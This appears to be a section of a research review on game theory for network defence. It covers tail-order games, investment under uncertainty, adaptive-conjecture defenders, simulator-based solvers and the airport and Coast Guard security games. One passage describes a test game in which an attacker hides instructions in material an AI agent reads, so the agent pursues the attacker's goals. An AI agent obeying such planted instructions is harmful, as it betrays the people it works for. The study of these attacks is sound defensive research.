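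The critics and the original researchers then wrote a correction together. *On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* (Rass, König and colleagues, 2021) includes an example with two attacks, two defences and three levels of damage. If only the worst level counts, the strategies are stable only when each side chooses between its two actions with equal probability, and the worst damage then occurs 30 per cent of the time. But the attacker can use the first attack every time, which keeps the chance of the worst damage at 30 per cent and raises the chance of middling damage from 20 to 25 per cent. The attacker gains by deviating, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

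Rass and colleagues instead used what they call a lexicographic Nash equilibrium. A player may still be able to gain on a less important level of damage by changing strategy, but the opponent can then respond in a way that hurts the player on a more important level. In the example, the defender could respond to the attacker's change by always using the second defence, which cuts the worst damage to 10 per cent. This argument depends on repeated play and on a defender who notices the change. In a single round, the attacker would still gain by deviating.

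The defender keeps its main guarantee because minimising the chance of the worst damage is an ordinary zero-sum game, which always has an equilibrium. Software can find the new solution by solving a series of linear programs. The first minimises the chance of the worst damage, and each later one does the same for the next-worst level without undoing the earlier results.

For continuous losses, the correction applies only to curves made of finitely many polynomial pieces. These can approximate any continuous curve, but doing so can take a lot of work, and the ranking may depend on which approximation the modeller picks. In one trial on artificial data, getting the error below 0.1 required a polynomial of order 2,456. Rass and colleagues suggest sorting losses into categories as one way to avoid this.

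### Does the uncertainty change the budget?

Fielder, König and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments*, tested how much uncertain payoffs matter to a firm buying protection. They used ten security controls, such as those in government checklists, and 13 types of vulnerability. For each control, they solved a zero-sum game to find the best way to use it at each level of strictness. They then used an optimiser to pick the combination that fits the budget and best protects the weakest target. To add uncertainty, they replaced each control's estimated effectiveness with a bell curve around the estimate, made the costs uncertain too, and raised the uncertainty in steps from zero to 25 per cent.

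As the uncertainty grew, the best combination of controls changed, but the expected damage hardly did. With a budget of 10 units, the best combination was controls 1, 3 and 9 when the uncertainty was 10 per cent or less, controls 1, 3 and 7 at 15 and 20 per cent, and controls 1, 3 and 10 at 25 per cent. The average expected damage, on a scale of 0 to 100, stayed between 26 and 29 throughout. With a budget of 25 units, it stayed between 13.2 and 14.2. The results varied more with a budget of 5 units, because few combinations were affordable and uncertain costs could push a good one over the limit.

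Controls 1 and 3 appeared in every best combination that Fielder and colleagues list, and provided much of the benefit. The remaining money could go to several controls of similar value, so a wrong estimate usually led to a different but still adequate choice. This is reassuring for a manager who has only rough numbers, and it matches the company's case, where the two best insurance policies were almost interchangeable.

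But the errors in the test were random and centred on the right values, so an overestimate for one control tended to offset an underestimate for another. Errors that affect every option in the same direction don't cancel out. If all the controls are weaker against one kind of attack than the experts believe, or if an attack is missing from the 13, every combination will look safer than it is. The company's assumption about its competitor could introduce the same kind of error. All 1,000 simulated competitors share the same taste for gambling, so if that assumption is wrong, running more simulations would not reveal the mistake.

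## Automated network defence that learns with a wrong model

When the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, security researchers first took it for a version of Petya, a known ransomware program. Many organisations responded as they would to ransomware, which delayed an effective response because the attackers' goal was destruction. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, use this case to motivate a program that defends a network even though its model of the attack may be wrong in the same way. The program keeps revising the model as alerts arrive.

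### Two players with conjectures

In the game, an intruder tries to take over a company's servers one at a time. The defender can recover all of them at once, which briefly interrupts service. At each step, each player either acts or waits. An attack compromises one more server with some probability, and a recovery resets the number of compromised servers to zero. The game is zero-sum, and the defender's loss grows with the number of compromised servers. Recovery also adds to the loss, though by less if there was an intruder to remove.

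The defender sees only the number of alerts, weighted by priority. The attacker sees the alerts, the compromised servers and everything the defender has done. Hammar and colleagues prove that with a single server, the defender's best response is simply to recover it once the probability that it is compromised reaches a threshold. With many servers, an exact solution takes far too long to compute, and it would assume that both players know the true game.

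Each player instead holds a conjecture, which is a list of candidate models with a probability for each. The candidates might differ in how many alerts ordinary clients cause, or in how often attacks succeed. The defender also has a probability for each number of steps the attacker might plan ahead. At every step, the defender's program does the following:

1. Read the new alerts.
2. Update the probabilities of the candidate models and planning depths by Bayes' rule.
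3. Draw one model and one planning depth at random from those probabilities, and treat them as true for now.
4. Update the probability of each number of compromised servers.
5. Work out what the attacker would do under the drawn model and depth.
6. Compare the defender's possible actions over the next few steps, assuming that it then returns to a fixed baseline strategy.
7. Take the first action of the best plan.

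The attacker's program works the same way but also has access to the defender's conjectures and planning depth. Planning a few steps ahead of a baseline is called rollout, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Hammar and colleagues prove that the strategy planned by rollout would be at least as good as the baseline if the drawn model were true. They also prove that if the drawn model correctly predicts the next ℓ steps, the planned strategy's distance from the best one is at most 2γ^ℓ/(1 − γ) times the baseline's distance, where γ is the weight on the next step's loss compared with this one's. With γ at 0.9, that factor is 18 for one step and drops below 1 only at 29 steps, so the second result guarantees little for short plans. Neither result puts a limit on the damage when the drawn model is wrong.

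### When every candidate is wrong

Suppose a network produces 18 alerts an hour on average, but the defender considers only two possible rates, 10 and 30, and so can never learn the true one. The hourly counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events that arrive at a steady average rate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly a candidate rate fits, as the average evidence per observation for the true rate over the candidate. For Poisson counts with true rate λ and candidate rate μ, it is λ ln(λ/μ) − λ + μ. This gives about 2.58 for 10 and 2.81 for 30, so 10 fits slightly better and the defender's belief eventually settles on it.

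The belief can take a long time to settle. On average, each hour multiplies the odds in favour of 10 by only 1.25, but a single hour with 22 alerts, a fairly ordinary number, multiplies the odds in favour of 30 by about 65. A defender who starts with equal probabilities has roughly a one-in-three chance of being more than 99 per cent sure of 30 after a day. The belief takes about seven weeks to favour 10 with 95 per cent reliability. During that time the defender is usually very confident in one of the two values, both of which are wrong.

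Bayes' rule does not reveal this, because it only compares the candidates with each other. Checking each candidate against the observed alert counts would help. If the rate were 10, about 1.4 per cent of hours would have 18 or more alerts. The defender sees that many in about half of all hours, which is strong evidence against 10. A similar check on low counts rules out 30.

The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined the Berk–Nash equilibrium for players whose models may be wrong. They named it partly after the statistician Robert Berk, who had studied where beliefs settle when the model is wrong. Each player has a set of candidate models, none of which has to be true. In equilibrium, each player acts optimally given its belief, and that belief puts weight only on the candidates that best fit what the player observes when everyone plays their equilibrium strategies.

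Which candidate fits best can depend on how the players act. Suppose the true rate is 18 alerts an hour when the defender restricts outside access to the network and 19 when it doesn't, and that both candidates, 10 and 30, ignore this difference. The two fit equally well at a true rate of 18.2. Suppose also that the defender restricts access when it believes the rate is 30 and opens access when it believes the rate is 10. While access is restricted, the evidence slowly shifts towards 10, so the defender opens access, and the evidence then shifts towards 30. At the Berk–Nash equilibrium, the defender restricts access 80 per cent of the time, so the average rate is 18.2 and the defender's belief stays where both choices seem equally good.

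Hammar and colleagues adapt this definition to players who plan only a few steps ahead, and also require the pattern of beliefs to have settled. They prove that probability shifts towards the best-fitting candidate models as long as the network stays the same. If the players' strategies also settle, they form a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they will settle. The equilibrium is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if the best-fitting model predicts the observations exactly and both players can plan indefinitely far ahead.

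### Tests on 64 emulated servers

Hammar and colleagues built a copy of a company network with 64 servers, using software containers with real web servers, real vulnerabilities and Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system. The emulated attacker chooses at random among network scans, password guessing and eight exploits. They collected about 100,000 measurements of the alert total from this network to estimate how it depends on the number of compromised servers. They ran four of their five tests in a simulation based on these estimates and the fifth on the emulated network.

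| What the defender didn't know | Truth on the list? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the attacker plans | Yes | Belief settled after 5 steps |
| Number of clients using the network | Yes | Settled after 18 steps; never settled when the number kept changing |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | No | Settled on the best-fitting values |
| That chance and the attacker's planning depth | Only the depth | Both settled, the depth much faster |
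| How alerts differ between clients and attackers | Yes | Adapted when the pattern changed |

In one run of the third test, the true chance of success was 100 per cent, but the defender's list of possible values ran only from 0 to 80 per cent, in steps of 5. A defender who settles on 80 per cent expects five attacks to compromise four servers, when they compromise all five. That mistake seems tolerable, but for the two tests where the truth was missing from the list, Hammar and colleagues report only how long the belief took to settle, not how much worse the wrong model made the defence. They did measure this in the first two tests, where the defence got worse as the belief moved further from the truth.

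The last test compared the program with two fixed Snort rules. One blocks addresses that cause high-priority alerts, and the other also blocks those that cause medium-priority alerts. The alert pattern changed halfway through the test. The table gives the share of traffic each rule would catch under the probabilities Hammar and colleagues chose for the two patterns.

| Rule | Clients blocked before | Attacks blocked before | Clients blocked after | Attacks blocked after |
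|---|---|---|---|---|
| High priority only | 5% | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| Medium and high | 15% | 60% | 60% | 90% |

Neither rule suits both periods. A defender could reasonably accept the second rule's 15 per cent at first and then change to the first rule, because the second would by then block most clients. In the test, the program was among the best at both sparing clients and blocking attacks, while each fixed rule did well at only one. However, the defender's list contained exactly the two true patterns, so the result shows only that the program can switch between known models, which is easier than coping with an unknown one.

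The defender also adapts more slowly after a long stable period, because the updating rule never discounts old evidence. With client traffic alone, the odds take about 39 steps of the second pattern to return to even after 50 steps of the first. After 5,000 steps of the first, they take about 3,900. The defender could fix this by giving older alerts less weight, but its belief would then fluctuate more when nothing has changed.

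Hammar and colleagues also compared computing times, with these averages from three runs.

| Method | Minutes to converge |
|---|---|
| Their program, 2 planning depths, 1 model | 7 |
| Their program, 1 planning depth, 192 models | 30 |
| Their program, 4 planning depths, 192 models | 195 |
| Reinforcement learning against a fixed attacker | 9 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | about 919 |
| Fictitious play | about 4,800 |
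| Exact solver | Did not converge |

They caution that the comparison isn't direct, because fictitious play solves a harder problem. It looks for a Nash equilibrium and assumes that the players have the correct model and unlimited computing power. Operators may find another result more useful. When both sides used reinforcement learning to find best responses, the defender's losses kept oscillating as the players adapted to each other in a cycle, while the losses under the new program were much steadier.

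The emulated network is part of a longer effort to test such strategies outside pure simulation. In his doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, Hammar (2024) observes that earlier response systems that came with proofs of optimality had been checked only on paper or in simulation. His method fits a game to measurements from an emulated network, solves the game in a fast simulation, and returns the solution to the emulator for testing and refinement. He and his colleagues built the platform, called CSLE, and made its code public. Its alerts come from real detection software, a clear improvement on invented payoffs. But the clients and attacks are scripted, and none of the eight exploits in the 64-server test is newer than 2017, so defenders would still have to test how well the fitted model works on their own traffic.

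### Growing a game inside a simulator

Another group of researchers starts with a detailed simulator and lets software discover the strategies. A strategy here is a complete program for playing one side, such as a trained neural network, and there are far too many to list. The usual method, known as the double oracle or policy-space response oracles, keeps a small pool of strategies for each side and repeats a loop:

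1. Simulate every defender strategy in the pool against every attacker strategy to fill in a payoff table.
2. Find the equilibrium of that table.
3. Train a new strategy for each side as the best response to the other side's equilibrium mix, and add it to the pool.
4. Stop when neither new strategy improves on the mix.

In the monitoring game, for example, the pool might start with a defender who never monitors and an attacker who always holds off. The attacker's best response is to attack, so attacking joins the pool. The defender's best response to an attack is to monitor, so monitoring joins too. The pool now contains all of both sides' strategies, so the loop finds the game's equilibrium and stops, because neither side has a better response to add.

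*CyGym* applies this loop to a simulated version of Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign that US agencies say has compromised critical infrastructure since at least mid-2021. The network consists of Windows servers, three of them domain controllers, which manage logins for the rest. Forty per cent of the machines start compromised. The defender can scan, clean, update or disconnect machines, or restore the whole network from a saved copy. The attacker chooses which machines to target and which exploits to use, and the defender has just as many choices. The software therefore looks for a better response, not necessarily the best one, by searching one machine at a time and combining the results.

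The table gives the defender's average payoff against the computed attacker. In the second column, the attacker also has one exploit that the defender doesn't know it has.

| Defence | Known exploits only | With a hidden exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Computed equilibrium | −14.7 | −32.4 |
| No defence | −38.4 | −108.4 |
| Weekly scan and monthly full reset | −442.2 | −1,500.1 |

The computed defence does best in both cases, but the weekly and monthly routine is a weak baseline, since it does more than ten times worse than no defence. The experiment doesn't show whether the routine is really that harmful or the simulator exaggerates the harm from a reset. The attacker's results also depend partly on the starting conditions. With known exploits only, an attacker that does nothing still earns 971 against the computed defence, compared with 1,328 for the computed attacker, because the idle attacker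 keeps collecting payoffs from machines it already holds.

An equilibrium strategy also may not be the best reply to what an opponent does. Against the routine defence, an attacker using the computed strategy earned 840, while one acting at random earned about 1,044. The same could happen to a defender facing an attacker with fixed habits.

### Larger networks and fewer simulations

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) extended the method to networks of up to 10,000 simulated devices. The software learns to score devices by how promising they are to act on, and considers only those with the highest scores. The number it considers grows from one device in a network of 10 to four in a network of 10,000. It also reuses earlier evaluations when nothing nearby has changed.

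The new method had the highest average payoff per device at every size. With 10,000 devices it scored 0.010, compared with 0.006 for the original *CyGym* solver and 0.007 for the best other method. With 10 devices it scored 51.5 and the next-best method scored 50.0, but each figure had an error margin of more than 20. All of these comparisons used two random seeds.

The measure is hard to interpret. When Lanier and Vorobeychik describe how the software converges, they average the attacker's and the defender's payoffs. If the main comparison does the same, a higher score could come from a more successful attacker rather than a safer network. They also define the game as zero-sum, which would make that average always zero. The results are therefore better evidence that the software can handle large networks than that it defends them well.

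Filling in the payoff table takes most of the computing time, since every pair of strategies needs many simulator runs and 14 strategies a side make 196 pairs. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, simulate only a few pairs and predict the rest with a small learned model. They give priority to pairs that the equilibrium is likely to use and whose payoffs the model is unsure of, and choose some pairs at random in case both estimates are wrong.

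They measure the result by its exploitability, the most that either player could gain by changing strategy, as a share of the payoff range. On an artificial game where they could calculate the exact answer, the method reached 0.024 after 256 simulated episodes, while the best competing method reached 0.091 with the same budget. Simulating every pair reached 0.036 after 784 episodes, and its difference from the new method could be due to chance. On a harder game about allocating soldiers to battlefields, simulating every pair was clearly better, at 0.045 against 0.082 for the new method.

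On *CyGym*, the researchers started with 25 of 36 pairs already simulated. Their method matched the best result in the test after one more simulation, while other methods needed most of the remaining 11. They got a similar result on a new game in which the machines are AI agents and the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The agent may then pursue the attacker's goals while still finishing its own task. The defender can audit, re-instruct, reset or isolate the agents. In both security games, the researchers measured exploitability only within the small pool, so they would have missed a better strategy that nobody had trained.

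### Who wrote the list of attacks

A simulator removes much of the defender's original uncertainty. Its designers assume a single attacker, choose which exploits exist and decide how many points each compromise is worth. *CyGym* takes its exploits from the US government's public vulnerability database and gives the attacker ten points for an attack through a domain controller and one point for any other attack.

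*CyGym* represents uncertainty about what the attacker can do, as Harsanyi proposed. Both players know a list of possible exploits and the probability of each. The attacker has one of them as its zero-day, and the cost of using any exploit it lacks is infinite. Once the attacker uses the zero-day, the defender knows about it and can change strategy. Lanier and Vorobeychik call the shared probabilities a weak requirement, because the modeller can make every exploit equally likely. This accounts for the defender not knowing which listed exploit the attacker has, but it leaves out exploits that aren't on the list.

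Lanier and colleagues build on a result that limits the effect of errors in the payoff table. If no payoff is wrong by more than a certain amount, the exploitability in the true game of the equilibrium computed from the table is at most twice that amount. So if a simulator gets every payoff right to within 5 per cent of the range, a defender who plays the resulting equilibrium can be exploited by at most 10 per cent of the range. They tighten this bound by counting only errors that the opponent's equilibrium strategy can bring into play. The guarantee could in principle cover differences between the simulator and a real network, although they say they don't consider a misspecified model.

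But the guarantee applies only to attacks that have a column in the table, and faster computation doesn't reduce the risk from attacks left out of it. Researchers could measure that risk by removing some exploits from the list, computing a defence, and then letting an attacker use the missing ones. The hidden-exploit test in *CyGym* comes close to this, but its defence was computed with the right probabilities for the exploits it might face.

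### Language models that write the game

An expert can take hours or days to draw the attack graph that a solver needs. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, have a language model draw it instead. They use the graph in Cut-the-Rope, a zero-sum game in which an attacker advances unseen through a network between the defender's inspections. One of the researchers is Stefan Rass, whose work on payoffs as distributions appeared in the section on budgets.

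The language model reads the logs of an AI agent that is trying to break into a system, and lists the machines, services and weaknesses it finds and how they connect. Ordinary software then removes loops and dead ends and solves the game in a few milliseconds. A second step turns the equilibrium into a short summary of likely attack paths and weak points and adds it to the agent's instructions. The cycle repeats about every 80 tool calls.

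The original game needs the probability that an attacker gets through each step, which the logs don't contain. The researchers replace it with a score based on how many messages and how much text and money the agent used to reach the next weakness, so the payoffs describe how hard each step was for this particular agent. A human intruder with a stolen password might find the same step trivial, so the solution is more relevant to guiding the agent than to deciding what a company should defend.

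Alias Robotics, a Spanish company, maintains CAI, the agent software in these tests, and most of the researchers work there. They report three kinds of test:

- On five security exercises, the language model's graphs contained 70 to 90 per cent of the points in graphs by two outside experts. The model was 60 to 245 times faster and more than 140 times cheaper.
- In 44 attempts to exploit Shellshock, a well-known flaw from 2014, agents with a digest from a language model succeeded 42.9 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the comparison group. The cost per success fell from $0.32 to $0.12.
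- In contests where teams of agents attacked and defended at once, a team whose attacker and defender shared one graph won 52.4 per cent of matches against an unguided team's 28.6 per cent. In a different contest, it won 55 per cent against 15 per cent for a team whose attacker and defender had separate graphs.

It is unclear what the second test compared. The abstract presents 20.0 per cent as the success rate without a digest, but a later passage gives it as the rate with a digest that fixed rules produced from the same equilibrium. If the later passage is right, the test shows that a language model writes more useful advice than a template, but not whether solving the game helped. The sample is also small. If each group had about 20 runs, with 4 successes in one and 9 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five.

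The most informative comparison would give some agents the attack graph without the equilibrium. The graph alone may help an agent by organizing what it has found so far, and only this comparison would separate that benefit from the effect of the game theory.

### Planning a recovery

Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, use a language model to plan the response to a break-in. In this setting the attacker doesn't react to the defender's actions, so this is a planning problem for one player, but it uses the same idea of a conjecture that improves as alerts arrive. Their language model has 14 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on ordinary hardware, and they trained it further on 50,000 example incidents with correct answers.

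The plan has to complete six tasks as quickly as possible: contain the attack, assess its extent, preserve the evidence, remove the attacker, strengthen the system and restore service. The agent guesses the attacker's tactic from the logs. It then proposes several next actions, simulates a number of complete recoveries following each one, and picks the action with the shortest average recovery time. It also predicts which alerts will come next. If the real alerts differ, a larger model, GPT-5.2, revises the guess about the tactic and the agent plans again.

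The defender with the alert rates of 10 and 30 lacked this prediction check, which can show that the current guess is wrong even if no other candidate looks better. Simulating each action to the end should also filter out suggestions that sound plausible but achieve nothing, a common failing of language models. However, the same model both proposes the actions and predicts their effects, so the same mistake may appear in both.

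Gao and colleagues tested their own agent on logs of past incidents from the research literature. They report recovery up to 23 per cent faster than with the leading general-purpose language models. Because the incidents were already over, the times are estimates for written plans, not measurements of actual network recovery.

The revision step also limits the language model unnecessarily, because its instructions require it to choose the new tactic from a list of common ones for that kind of incident. If an unusual attack uses a tactic that isn't on the list, the planner settles on the nearest wrong one, much as the defender with two alert rates settles on 10. A language model trained on a wide range of security writing could suggest tactics outside the list, but the planner would then need a way to reject any that the model made up.

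## Where security games were adopted, and why cyber defence teams rarely use them

Security agencies have used game theory to plan their defences since 2007, but mainly to protect places rather than computers. Milind Tambe's research group, then at the University of Southern California, built the best-known systems. *From physical security to cybersecurity* (Sinha, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) gives a history of these systems.

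| System | User | What it schedules | In use from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police | Road checkpoints, then dog patrols in the terminals | August 2007 |
| IRIS | US Federal Air Marshal Service | Armed marshals on international flights | 2009 |
| PROTECT | US Coast Guard | Boat patrols in Boston, then New York and other ports | April 2011 |

### How the software writes a schedule

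Before ARMOR, the airport police set up one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and went through the roads in a fixed order. Anyone who watched for a few weeks could have predicted the next one.

Pita, Jain and colleagues, in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, describe the replacement, a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The police commit to probabilities, and each type of attacker sees them and then picks a road or stays away. The payoffs for a road depend on the damage an attacker could do by using it, the type of attacker, and the chance that a checkpoint there would catch them, which falls when traffic is heavy. Police experts supplied the estimates. The software then works as follows:

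1. Officers enter the number of checkpoints, the length of each time slot and the number of days.
2. The software lists every combination of roads and builds a payoff table for each type of attacker.
3. It finds the probabilities that are best for the police, given each type's best reply.
4. It draws one combination at random for each time slot.
5. Officers review the result and can force or forbid a checkpoint. The software warns them if a change goes strongly against the probabilities.

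Suppose there are three roads and two checkpoints, and the third road leads to nothing valuable. Pita and colleagues suggest the software might put the checkpoints on the first two roads 70 per cent of the time and on each of the other pairs 15 per cent of the time. Each valuable road then has a checkpoint 85 per cent of the time and the third road 30 per cent, so an attacker risks meeting a checkpoint even on the third road.

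In the dog patrol games, the police had 784 possible actions and faced four types of attacker with eight actions each. Checking every combination of the attackers' replies would mean solving 4,096 linear programs. ARMOR instead used a yes-or-no variable for each reply, as the web application model did, and solved these games within 80 seconds. The older method could handle only two types of attacker in 20 minutes.

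The air marshals' problem is far larger, because 20 marshals and 1,000 flights allow more than 10⁴¹ schedules. Tsai, Rathi and colleagues modelled it as a Stackelberg game in which the marshals commit to a flight schedule first. Some optimal mix uses only a few of these schedules, so the solver starts with a handful and keeps adding the one that would improve the result most until no addition helps, much as the *CyGym* solver grows its pool of strategies.

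### When the inputs are slightly wrong

The standard model assumes that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs exactly, and that the attacker observes the defender's schedule perfectly and always chooses the best target. A small game from Sinha and colleagues shows the risk of these assumptions. A defender can guard one of two targets at a time. At either target, the attacker gains 1 from a success and loses 1 if caught. The defender gets 10 for catching an attacker at the first target and 0 if the attack succeeds. At the second target, the defender gets 0 for a catch and −10 for a successful attack, so it strongly prefers an attack on the first.

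The attacker prefers whichever target has less protection. In the standard solution, the guard spends half the time at each target, so the attacker has no preference and is assumed to pick the one that suits the defender, which is the first. If the guard spends 51 per cent of the time at the second target instead, the attacker has a reason to pick the first.

The table gives the defender's average payoff against three attackers. The first is the attacker in the model. The second gains 3 from a success at the second target. The third has the model's payoffs but makes mistakes according to the quantal response model from the section on honeypots, with a sensitivity λ of 1.5.

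| Time at second target | Attacker as modelled | Second target worth 3 | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 4.90 | −4.90 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 4.00 | −4.00 | 1.17 |
| 67% | 3.30 | 3.30 | 1.55 |
| 72% | 2.80 | 2.80 | 1.62 |

The 51 per cent plan is almost the best possible against the attacker it was designed for, but the worst in the table against the other two. It also fails against an attacker who has the payoffs it was designed for but misjudges the guard's rates by just over one percentage point.

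Robust Stackelberg methods give up some payoff to protect against such errors. BRASS allows for errors in the attacker's payoffs, RECON for patrols that don't go as planned and attackers who misread them, and URAC for all of these plus uncertainty about the attacker's rationality. The defender enters a range for each uncertain number, and the software finds the plan with the best worst case. If the defender knows only that a success at the second target is worth between 1 and 3, and the attacker always picks the better target, the best plan is to guard the second target two-thirds of the time. This guarantees a payoff of about 3.3, compared with almost 5 if the defender knew the value was 1.

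URAC assumes only that an imperfect attacker attacks better targets more often than worse ones. This assumption is safe but weak. In this game, the attacker might attack the two targets almost equally often, so no plan guarantees the defender more than about 0.

An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, assume that attackers follow the quantal response model, in which λ measures how rational they are. With Boston's payoffs, a λ of 0.5 made attacks almost random and a λ of 4 made them almost perfectly rational, so they took these as the limits. They computed a schedule for each of several values in between, tested each one against attackers from the whole range and chose 1.5, whose schedule did best on average. If one target is worth 1 more than another, an attacker with a λ of 0.5 prefers it by odds of 1.6 to 1, and one with a λ of 4 by 55 to 1.

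In simulations, An and colleagues also changed the chance of covering each target by up to 10 or 20 percentage points, as might happen when a crew has to leave a patrol. The PROTECT schedule did better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker, and its advantage grew as the changes got larger. The other schedule leaves several targets tied as the defender's weakest point, so a missed patrol at any of them makes the plan worse, while PROTECT's usually has only one such target.

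More elaborate models of attackers don't always help. Sinha and colleagues describe a 46-week experiment in which volunteers played poachers choosing where to set snares in a wildlife park. A model that allowed poachers to differ from one another performed poorly in every round, while a simpler model that treated them all alike did better, probably because it had fewer quantities to estimate from the same data.

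### What the evaluations could measure

Much of the reported improvement was calculated by assuming the model is correct. On one Friday in Pita and colleagues' tests, six dog units assigned to terminals with equal probability gave the police an average payoff of −1.47, while three units scheduled by ARMOR gave 1.37. The difference shows how much weighting the terminals helps if the payoffs are right.

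In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) tested the payoffs by making every successful attack four times as bad for the police. The schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and barely changed with two. But this test changed only the defender's payoffs, which matter less, because in these games, as in the monitoring game, the defender's probabilities depend heavily on the attacker's payoffs. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the schedule arbitrarily.

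The researchers also tested ARMOR's schedules on people, who played a game in which they tried to steal treasure guarded by pirates. The schedules did better than guarding every target with equal probability in every condition, including one in which the players couldn't observe the guards. However, the researchers told the players what each target was worth, whereas real attackers decide that for themselves.

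Evidence that ARMOR improved security at the airport is thin. In January 2009, seven stops at its checkpoints turned up firearms, which led to five arrests. Nobody knows how many weapons got through, and the researchers had no access to comparable arrest figures from before ARMOR. A larger security budget had also paid for several checkpoints at once instead of one, so even a clear improvement might not have been due to the software. Taylor and colleagues considered switching the system on and off on different days but judged this impractical at best and unethical at worst. They concede that the evaluations didn't measure deterrence, the system's cost or any delays to travellers.

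The Coast Guard released more information. Before PROTECT, its Boston patrols peaked on one day of the week and dropped on another, and its visits to the most valuable targets varied from day to day. With PROTECT, the weekly pattern disappeared and those targets had consistent coverage. A team of mock attackers judged the patrols a better deterrent than before. Crews also began to report illicit activity, which nobody had documented before, and An and colleagues treat this as evidence for the model. But the mock attackers had also given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, which could explain the reports.

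The best field test was on the Los Angeles metro, where passengers could board without passing a ticket barrier and officers made random checks. Sinha and colleagues report that over 21 days, officers following a game-theoretic schedule caught significantly more fare evaders than officers who followed a random schedule and adjusted it using live information. In a separate blind test, outside evaluators preferred the software's plan for 90 officers to one that had taken human schedulers almost a day.

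Fare evasion is an unusually easy case for a security game because it happens every day, so three weeks of checks produce plenty of data, and because the evader's main payoffs are the ticket price and the fine. The most convincing trial therefore took place where the defender was least uncertain about the attacker.

### What the air marshals used it for

The latest public evidence of a security game in use is GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016), a report by the US Congress's auditors, which confirms that the marshals were using IRIS for international flights. Officials first divided the marshals between domestic and international flights according to the travel budget and the number of staff. At quarterly meetings, they used intelligence reports to decide what share of flights to cover at each foreign destination. They then ran the proposed flights through IRIS to make sure the pattern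 wasn't predictable.

On this account, the marshals valued the program mainly for its randomness, while people made most of the judgements about risk. Officials consulted 30 experts to choose which regions to focus on for domestic flights. They expected to need another 7 to 10 years to develop a risk score for each flight, the kind of number a game needs for its payoffs.

Whether the agencies still use ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT in 2026 is unclear.

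### From an airport to a company network

The airport police could list everything that mattered to their model, which was a few roads and terminals, a known number of dogs, and attackers who had to come in somewhere. Sinha and colleagues state this as a key assumption of security games: the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether it is guarded.

Company networks don't fit this assumption. An intruder who takes over one server may find passwords for ten more, so the damage depends on what else the intruder can reach. "Guarded" is also hard to define, since a detection system may catch one exploit on a machine and miss another. Most companies could list their servers with some effort, but they can't list exploits they don't know about.

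The airport also had to decide every shift where to send its dogs, each of which could be in only one place at a time. Since the dogs had to go somewhere, choosing terminals at random took no extra resources. Software can watch many machines at once, and switching it off at random would often save little. The nearest equivalent to a dog patrol is an analyst's time, which a company does have to ration.

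Auditing employees' access to private records is one cyber problem that fits the airport model fairly well. Hospitals and large internet companies have to check whether employees looked at records without a good reason, but they have far more log entries than their auditors can inspect. Sinha and colleagues describe "audit games", in which the auditor commits to inspection rates and a level of punishment, and employees respond. The level of punishment is limited because harsh penalties make for a hostile workplace. The organisation knows who its employees are and has a complete list of accesses, so it faces much less uncertainty about players and actions than it would with outside attackers.

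The airport defence also had the advantage of being visible to attackers. Local television and national magazines covered ARMOR, and Taylor and colleagues note that publicity doesn't weaken a schedule designed for an attacker who already knows the probabilities. A remote attacker can't watch analysts choose which alerts to open, so the defender loses much of the benefit of committing first unless it can publicise its monitoring credibly.

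Staff also kept the final say. ARMOR allowed officers to override the schedule, though Taylor and colleagues report that they hadn't done so. The first schedules for dog patrols were detailed, and officers preferred a later version that left them room to respond to events. The Coast Guard reacted similarly to a plan that routed boats from target to target, so An and colleagues grouped the targets into nine patrol areas, which also avoided measuring travel times between hundreds of pairs of targets. A security team could keep the same control over decisions it makes daily or weekly, such as which machines to examine. It couldn't review each decision by a program that blocks traffic within milliseconds, so it could only set limits in advance.

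### How sure is it that cyber teams don't use game theory?

Collins and colleagues say in both their abstract and introduction that, to their knowledge, game theory has seen little use in cybersecurity practice. They cite no survey in either place. Their own evidence is a search of research papers, which can't show what companies do. A company that used a game to assign its analysts would have little reason to publish it.

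In 2015, Sinha and colleagues listed every deployment of security games they could, from airports to fisheries. For computer networks, they described research on packet inspection, honeypots and audits, but named no organisation using it. They were keen to show practical results and would probably have mentioned one if they had known of it, which is some indirect evidence that cyber defence teams rarely used security games.

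That evidence is old, and there are partial exceptions. Alias Robotics, the Spanish company whose researchers added a game solver to an AI hacking agent, comes close to having a product based on a game-theoretic model. The document-management company in the section on budgets gave researchers a real case to analyse, but it may not have followed their advice. It is therefore plausible that cyber teams rarely use these models, but this has not been measured well. Interviews with the people who set security budgets and write the rules for handling alerts would test the claim better than another literature search.

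### Why adoption might be rare

Cyber defence teams can't reliably measure the inputs to a security game, which is the most common explanation for why they rarely use one. But the agencies that adopted security games had the same problem. The Los Angeles police estimated attackers' payoffs from expert opinion. The Coast Guard hired risk analysts to value Boston's targets by the deaths, injuries and economic damage an attack would cause, then assumed for simplicity that attackers gain exactly what the defender loses. Neither agency knew what a terrorist wanted, so unknown payoffs alone can't explain the difference. The agencies did have a reliable list of targets and of ways to reach them, so uncertainty about which actions are possible is probably the greater obstacle for networks.

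Rough payoff estimates may also be easier to tolerate when attacks are rare. An airport can use a wrong payoff table for years without noticing a problem, whereas a company under constant attack may soon have evidence that its model is wrong.

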